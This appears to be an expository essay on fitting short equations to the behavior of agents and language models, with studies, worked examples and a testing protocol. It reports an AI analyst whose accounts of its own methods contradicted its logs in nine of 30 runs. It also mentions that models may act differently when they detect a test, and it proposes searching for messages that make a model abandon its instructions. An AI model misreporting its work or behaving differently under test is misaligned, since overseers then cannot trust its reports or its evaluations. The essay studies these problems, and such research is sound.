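
z(t+1) = 1.2z(t) − 0.2z(t)³.

If the log contains only stances between 0.9 and 1, the straight line z(t+1) = 0.6z(t) + 0.4 is off by at most 0.006. If an unusually strong message then pushes the agent to −0.5, the line predicts a stance of 0.1 on the next turn and a return to 1 soon after. The agent actually moves to −0.575 and settles at −1.

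Holding out a random part of the log would not reveal this, so the researcher must start the agent from a different state. If that is impossible, holding out the most extreme conversations is a better test than holding out random ones.

One of the investigations by Ji and colleagues shows how badly a better fit can mislead. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its model of two populations and reduced the error on its own experiments by 76%. On the hidden tests, the error rose from 0.29 to 126 times the system's normal variation. The revision had removed a term that kept the second population, b, from growing without limit. At the lowest setting of the nutrient feed, the new equation was

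db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²,

which grows forever once b exceeds 0.97. The model's experiments at that setting had never reached 0.97.

*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves conditions under which data from one region determine behavior in another. They studied systems with several resting states or other long-term behaviors, each with its own basin, the set of starting points that lead to it. If the library contains the right terms and only one equation built from it fits the recorded trajectory, data from one basin determine the behavior in every basin. For the agent with two resting stances, exact data and a library of z and z³ would be enough. But if we add a very large number of terms to be safe, several equations will again fit equally well.

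Flexible models without a library have no such guarantee. Göring and colleagues proved that infinitely many of them fit one basin perfectly and fail elsewhere. They also trained three kinds of model, including neural networks, on one basin of the Duffing oscillator, a standard system with two resting states. All three failed in the other basin. Limited capacity was not the cause, because when they took networks that had already learned both basins and trained them further on only one, the error in the other rose about 20-fold.

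A model can still succeed in a basin it wasn't trained on. *Learning Beyond Experience* (Norton, Zhang and Girvan, 2025) used reservoir computers, which are random recurrent networks in which training adjusts only the output layer. After training on ten trajectories from one basin of the Duffing oscillator, a reservoir computer correctly predicted that a second resting state existed and where it was. The method also worked on a magnetic pendulum. Both systems are simple, and the theorem allows such successes, but it also implies that scores computed in the first basin can't be used to distinguish a network that will succeed from one that will fail.

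### Averages that describe no agent

Suppose each agent in a large group starts out opposed to a proposal (0), and at every turn has a 20% chance of switching permanently to full support (1). The group average p follows

p(t+1) = 0.8p(t) + 0.2.

SINDy would recover this equation from a large enough group. After three turns the average support is 0.49 because about half of the agents support the proposal completely and the rest haven't changed their position at all. But the equation seems to describe agents whose support grows gradually. The same thing can happen with repeated runs of a single language model if each run settles on a position at a random moment.

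The mistake is visible in the individual runs, none of which passes through 0.49. A more general test is to compare the whole distribution of predicted stances with the actual distribution, rather than comparing their averages.

Agents that follow different rules create a similar problem. If a supportive message raises one agent's stance by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, a single equation fitted to both agents gives messages a coefficient of zero. The researcher should fit each agent separately and use each equation to predict the other agents' behavior, as in the rock-paper-scissors study.

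### Rules that change between contexts and versions

A provider may update a model during a study. Suppose the update changes the agent's rule from 0.7z + 0.2u to 0.7z + 0.1u. Under steady support, z settles at 0.67 with the old rule and 0.33 with the new one. If half the log comes from each version and the messages are random, the pooled coefficient of u will be about 0.15, which is wrong for both versions.

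A researcher can detect such changes by rerunning a few fixed conversations throughout the study. In this example, one supportive message to a neutral agent produces an average stance of 0.2 before the update and 0.1 after it. If single replies have a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 100 repeats gives a standard error of 0.01, so the change is easy to see. *ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) tested a model for which OpenAI had published no dated version. The paper reported the dates of its runs and warned that the model behind the name might change.

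A different system prompt can have the same effect as an update. The researcher can treat the prompt as another input, but may then need terms for how it changes the agent's response to messages. To test for this effect, the researcher can fit the equation under one prompt and predict behavior under another without refitting, because refitting the coefficients first would prevent the test from showing that they changed.

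### Searching until something looks simple

In a log of eight independent observations, a term unrelated to the agent's behavior will explain at least half of the variance about 5% of the time. If a researcher tries 40 such terms, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one will do this well is 87%. The resulting equation has a single term and a respectable fit, so a reader who sees only that equation has no reason to doubt it.

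The researcher can test for this by shuffling the target values and repeating the entire search, including every library and threshold tried the first time. If shuffled data often yield an equally short and accurate equation, the original equation is weak evidence. Testing the equation on new data is better still, because a useless term has only a 5% chance of doing as well again.

More searching can lower the training error without improving predictions. Derner and colleagues first modeled a mobile robot's motion using PySR's default settings. They then allowed more functions and chose the formula that best simulated the training data. The training error fell from 0.065 to 0.026 meters, but the average test error rose from 0.050 to 0.056 meters. Similarly, Ji and colleagues found 48 investigations in which a language model submitted a final program that was worse than an earlier one fitted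 to the same data. In 35 of them, the final program had the lower training error.

Language models now carry out such searches from start to finish, so readers may rely on a model's own account of what it tried. Derner and colleagues checked these accounts. GPT-6.1 Sol ran 30 analyses of measurements from the robot, a laboratory fermenter and a rotating disc with friction. In each analysis, it chose its own methods, recommended one equation and described how it had found it. Separate software prevented the model from accessing the test data and recorded every command.

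In nine of the 30 accounts, one claim about how the model had chosen the equation's structure contradicted the log or went beyond it. Some accounts credited a choice to an analysis that the model had run only afterward. Others described a comparison on part of the data as if it had covered all of it. The reported coefficients matched the scripts in all 30 cases, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. Another language model first assessed the accounts, and the researchers then verified its assessment by hand. A reader needs the log to learn how many equations an automated analyst tried and in what order.

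### A coefficient called stubbornness

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model and similar models of opinion, researchers often call the weight on an agent's first opinion its "stubbornness". Suppose two agents both have a stubbornness of 0.2. The first agent's software repeats the agent's first opinion in every prompt. The second agent gets no reminders but keeps returning to its first opinion. When the researcher deletes the reminders, the first agent's stubbornness drops to zero, so its apparent stubbornness came from the software.

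The numbers also depend on the unit of time, as in the debates that Probine and colleagues modeled. An agent that keeps 90% of its stance after each message keeps only 35% after ten, so the same agent can look stubborn when measured over one message and easily led when measured over ten.

Sometimes the analyst's settings determine a fitted coefficient. In one fermenter analysis by Derner and colleagues, the language model reported a fitted rate of 0.5 per second for the return to atmospheric pressure, which was exactly the upper limit it had set to keep the simulation numerically stable. Its account disclosed this as a limitation, but a reader who saw only the table of coefficients might have taken the rate for a property of the fermenter.

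Before naming a coefficient after a mental trait such as stubbornness, a researcher should check whether it predicts behavior in other settings. For example, we might expect a stubborn agent to also keep its answer when a user wrongly disputes its arithmetic. If the coefficient doesn't predict this, a neutral name such as "weight on the first opinion" is better.

### What a wrong model is still good for

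An equation can be useful even if it gets the mechanism wrong. In *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, Rowan (2026) treats engineering models mainly as tools for prediction and accepts that some work only within a narrow scope. On this view, a short equation for an agent is justified if it predicts the agent's behavior accurately where people need predictions, regardless of what happens inside the network.

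In some cases, it is even possible to put a limit on the error. Suppose an equation's one-step predictions are never off by more than ε in some range, and any error in its starting value shrinks by at least a factor L, below 1, at each step. A forecast that starts from the correct state can then never be off by more than

ε + Lε + L²ε + … = ε/(1 − L),

as long as the agent and the forecast both stay in that range. For the straight line fitted to the agent with two resting stances, ε is 0.006 and L is 0.6, so the error never exceeds 0.015. The line has the wrong terms and no second resting stance, but it is a good forecasting tool for stances between 0.9 and 1.

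Tests can also put an upper bound on how often a model fails. If an equation stays within its tolerance in all 300 randomly chosen conversations, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for conversations drawn in the same way, so it does not cover a user who is deliberately looking for a weak point.

The defense therefore covers forecasts of a stated quantity, to a stated accuracy, for a tested range of inputs and a particular version of the agent. It also covers using those forecasts, for example to decide when to send a reminder, if the tests included reminders. It does not cover claims about traits, internal computation or untested inputs.

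Rowan argues that certain models can discover mechanisms and so predict beyond their data, but this argument relies on the same assumption as SINDy, that the true equations are short. Any claim about a trained network's behavior outside the tested range therefore needs separate evidence.

### Reconstructing agents whose code is known

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tested how well language models can reconstruct an agent from its behavior, using agents whose code the researchers had. The agents were 75 game-playing programs written by language models, each 29 to 443 lines of code. They were the strongest players from a larger pool, 15 for each of five games.

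Twelve language models tried to reconstruct these programs from their behavior. In each of five rounds, a model saw the hidden program play 20 games against various opponents. It could also write up to five opponents of its own to provoke revealing moves before revising its copy. The researchers gave the copy and the hidden program the same game situations and measured how much their actions differed on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's score was the share of the initial difference it had eliminated, so reducing the difference from 0.50 to 0.14 would score 72%.

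The best model, GPT-5, scored 72% on average, and the worst, GPT-oss-120b, scored 34%. A hidden program's playing strength had almost no relation to how hard it was to copy. The scores are somewhat inflated because they use each model's best round. Depending on the model, 16% to 55% of the final copies were worse than an earlier version. The test games used opponents from the same pool as the observed games, so the scores don't measure how the copies would behave in unfamiliar situations. The researchers had the true code but compared only actions, so the benchmark measures held-out prediction, not structural recovery.

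Rahmani and colleagues tested whether active experiments help by running four of the models with and without the option of writing their own opponents. The table shows the average difference from the hidden program's actions, first without experiments and then with them, where lower is better.

| Model | BattleSnake | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.17 → 0.15 | 0.37 → 0.31 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
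| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.21 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.21 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.44 → 0.38 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.27 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.44 | 0.12 → 0.05 | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.20 → 0.19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.24 → 0.21 | 0.30 → 0.36 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.31 → 0.33 |

The paper reports that experiments helped in 16 of the 20 combinations, but its table shows 12 improvements, three ties and five declines. DeepSeek improved in every game. GPT-5.4-mini had an average gain of zero because a large decline in BattleSnake offset smaller gains elsewhere. Most differences are small, and in three games, repeated runs by one model varied about as much as the hidden programs did. The evidence that experiments help is therefore modest. The quality of the experiments may matter more than their number, since weaker models often wrote opponents that did nothing.

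The imperfect copies were still useful. In a separate tournament, five models wrote programs to beat 20 of the hidden ones. The models won more often when they had a reconstructed copy than when they knew only the rules, and most often when they had the true code.

The hidden programs all ran fixed code that did not change when tested. A language model may detect a test and behave differently, so success on this benchmark is only a first step toward describing how such a model behaves.

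### Searching for inputs that refute an equation

An experiment is most informative when the equations that still fit the data predict different results for it. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses experiments on this basis. A language model suggests which mathematical operations to try, and PySR fits up to three candidate equations. The software then looks for the starting point from which their predictions differ most, runs the real system from there, adds the result to the data and repeats the process.

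If two predictions differ by d, at least one of them must be wrong by at least d/2. For the agent with two resting stances, the straight line and the true cubic rule almost agree between 0.9 and 1. Starting from −0.5, they predict 0.1 and −0.575, so a single experiment there will show that at least one of the equations is wrong by at least 0.33.

In simulations of 30 systems, this method recovered the correct form of the equations for 26, compared with 23 when the starting points were random. The difference is small and based on one run per system, but the random version was also less stable, and at some point lost the correct equations for six systems it had already solved. If all the candidates share the same mistake, their predictions agree, so the method doesn't target the experiments that would reveal it. Some experiments should therefore be random or come from people who haven't seen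 the equations.

*Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) treats this kind of search as a game in which an opponent picks the intervention that makes a model look worst. If each experiment eliminates half of the remaining candidates, ten are enough to reduce 1,000 candidates to one. But Eslami proves that the search cannot distinguish between models that make the same predictions under every available intervention.

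Engineers use a related search to find failures in the system itself. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, applied it to a magnet that a neural network keeps floating at a target height. They fitted an equation to the magnet and network together, and used it to compute target heights that should make the magnet break a requirement, such as settling within two seconds. They then tried those targets in the original simulation. Whenever the magnet still met the requirement, they had found an error in the equation, so they added the run to the data, refitted the equation and searched again. For two requirements the search always found a failure within four rounds, and for a third it found one in six out of ten attempts.

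Researchers could use the same approach to search for messages that the equation predicts will make a language model abandon its instructions. Finding a message that works would be direct evidence of a failure, but finding none would be weak evidence of safety, because an equation that wrongly predicts good behavior steers the search away from the dangerous inputs.

### A protocol for testing a fitted equation

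The steps below begin with the cheapest checks, so that a method that cannot work fails early.

1. Recover a known agent. Build an agent that follows a chosen rule, have a language model express its stance in text, and analyze the text with the same scoring, log length and library as in the real study. Include an agent that ignores its inputs, to see how often the method invents a response. If the method cannot recover the chosen rule here, its results for a real agent mean little.

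2. Fix the library and the metrics in advance. Write down the state variables, candidate terms, thresholds, range of inputs and acceptable error, and lock away the final test data. Record every fit. Include properties that any acceptable equation must have, such as keeping the stance on its scale. Derner and colleagues required that a disc at rest with no voltage should never accelerate away from its resting position. The best PySR formulas predicted the test data about as well as the language model's equations, but all of them broke this rule.

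3. Compare the equation with simple and black-box baselines. A forecast of no change and a plain average show whether the equation adds anything. A recurrent network shows how much predictable behavior the equation may have missed. If the network does much better, the equation probably lacks a term or a state variable. Equal scores show only that the equation is adequate for the inputs tested.

4. Report how stable each term is. Use an ensemble of fits to resampled conversations, and also try other reasonable libraries, time steps and scoring methods. Give each term's inclusion frequency and the range of its coefficient. Add a meaningless variable as a check. In the study by Ji and colleagues, 115 of 127 final programs for systems with uninformative measurements tried to predict at least one of them, although the instructions had warned about such measurements. Even a stable term can be a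 substitute.

5. Predict new interventions. Publish or lock away the forecasts before running the experiments, and don't refit afterward. Include inputs on which rival equations disagree, inputs outside the original range, and long runs in which the equation has to use its own earlier predictions. Kötz and colleagues found that the formula with the most accurate rates of change was not the most accurate over a full run. Report the worst result as well as the average.

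6. Check internal activations where access allows. If the equation includes a running estimate of reward, look for a quantity in the network that tracks it, then change that quantity and see whether behavior changes by the predicted amount. Finding only a correlation is weaker evidence, because the network may represent the quantity without using it. If the change has no effect, the equation may still forecast well, but the researcher should drop the claim that the network computes its behavior this way.
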